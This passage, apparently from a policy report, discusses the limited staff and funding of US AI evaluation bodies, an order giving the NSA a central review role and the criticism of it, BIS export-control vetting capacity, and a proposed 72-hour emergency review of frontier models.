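The United States has few such people in its civilian agencies. Rasser puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at about 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The centre has nevertheless carried out more than 40 evaluations. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many work on subjects other than the safety of frontier models.

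The June order gives the central role to the NSA, which has more money and more hacking expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the government and do not depend on AI developers for money. The Congressional Research Service says the order provides no new funding.

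Companies do most of the vetting, but BIS has to check that they do it, and for that it needs investigators who can trace owners through foreign company registers and visit data centres in other countries. In 2024 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule creates many more customer files to check in that region, and the sellers who collect them have an interest in completing the sale.

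A fast review also depends on earlier testing. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for claims like Amazon's, followed by a temporary order if the claim holds up. Developers spend months testing their own models, so three days would be far too short to test one from scratch. Rasser thinks the emergency review could work because reviewers would check one claim against results they already had from a compulsory review before release. Under a voluntary system, they would have those results only for developers that had chosen to take part.
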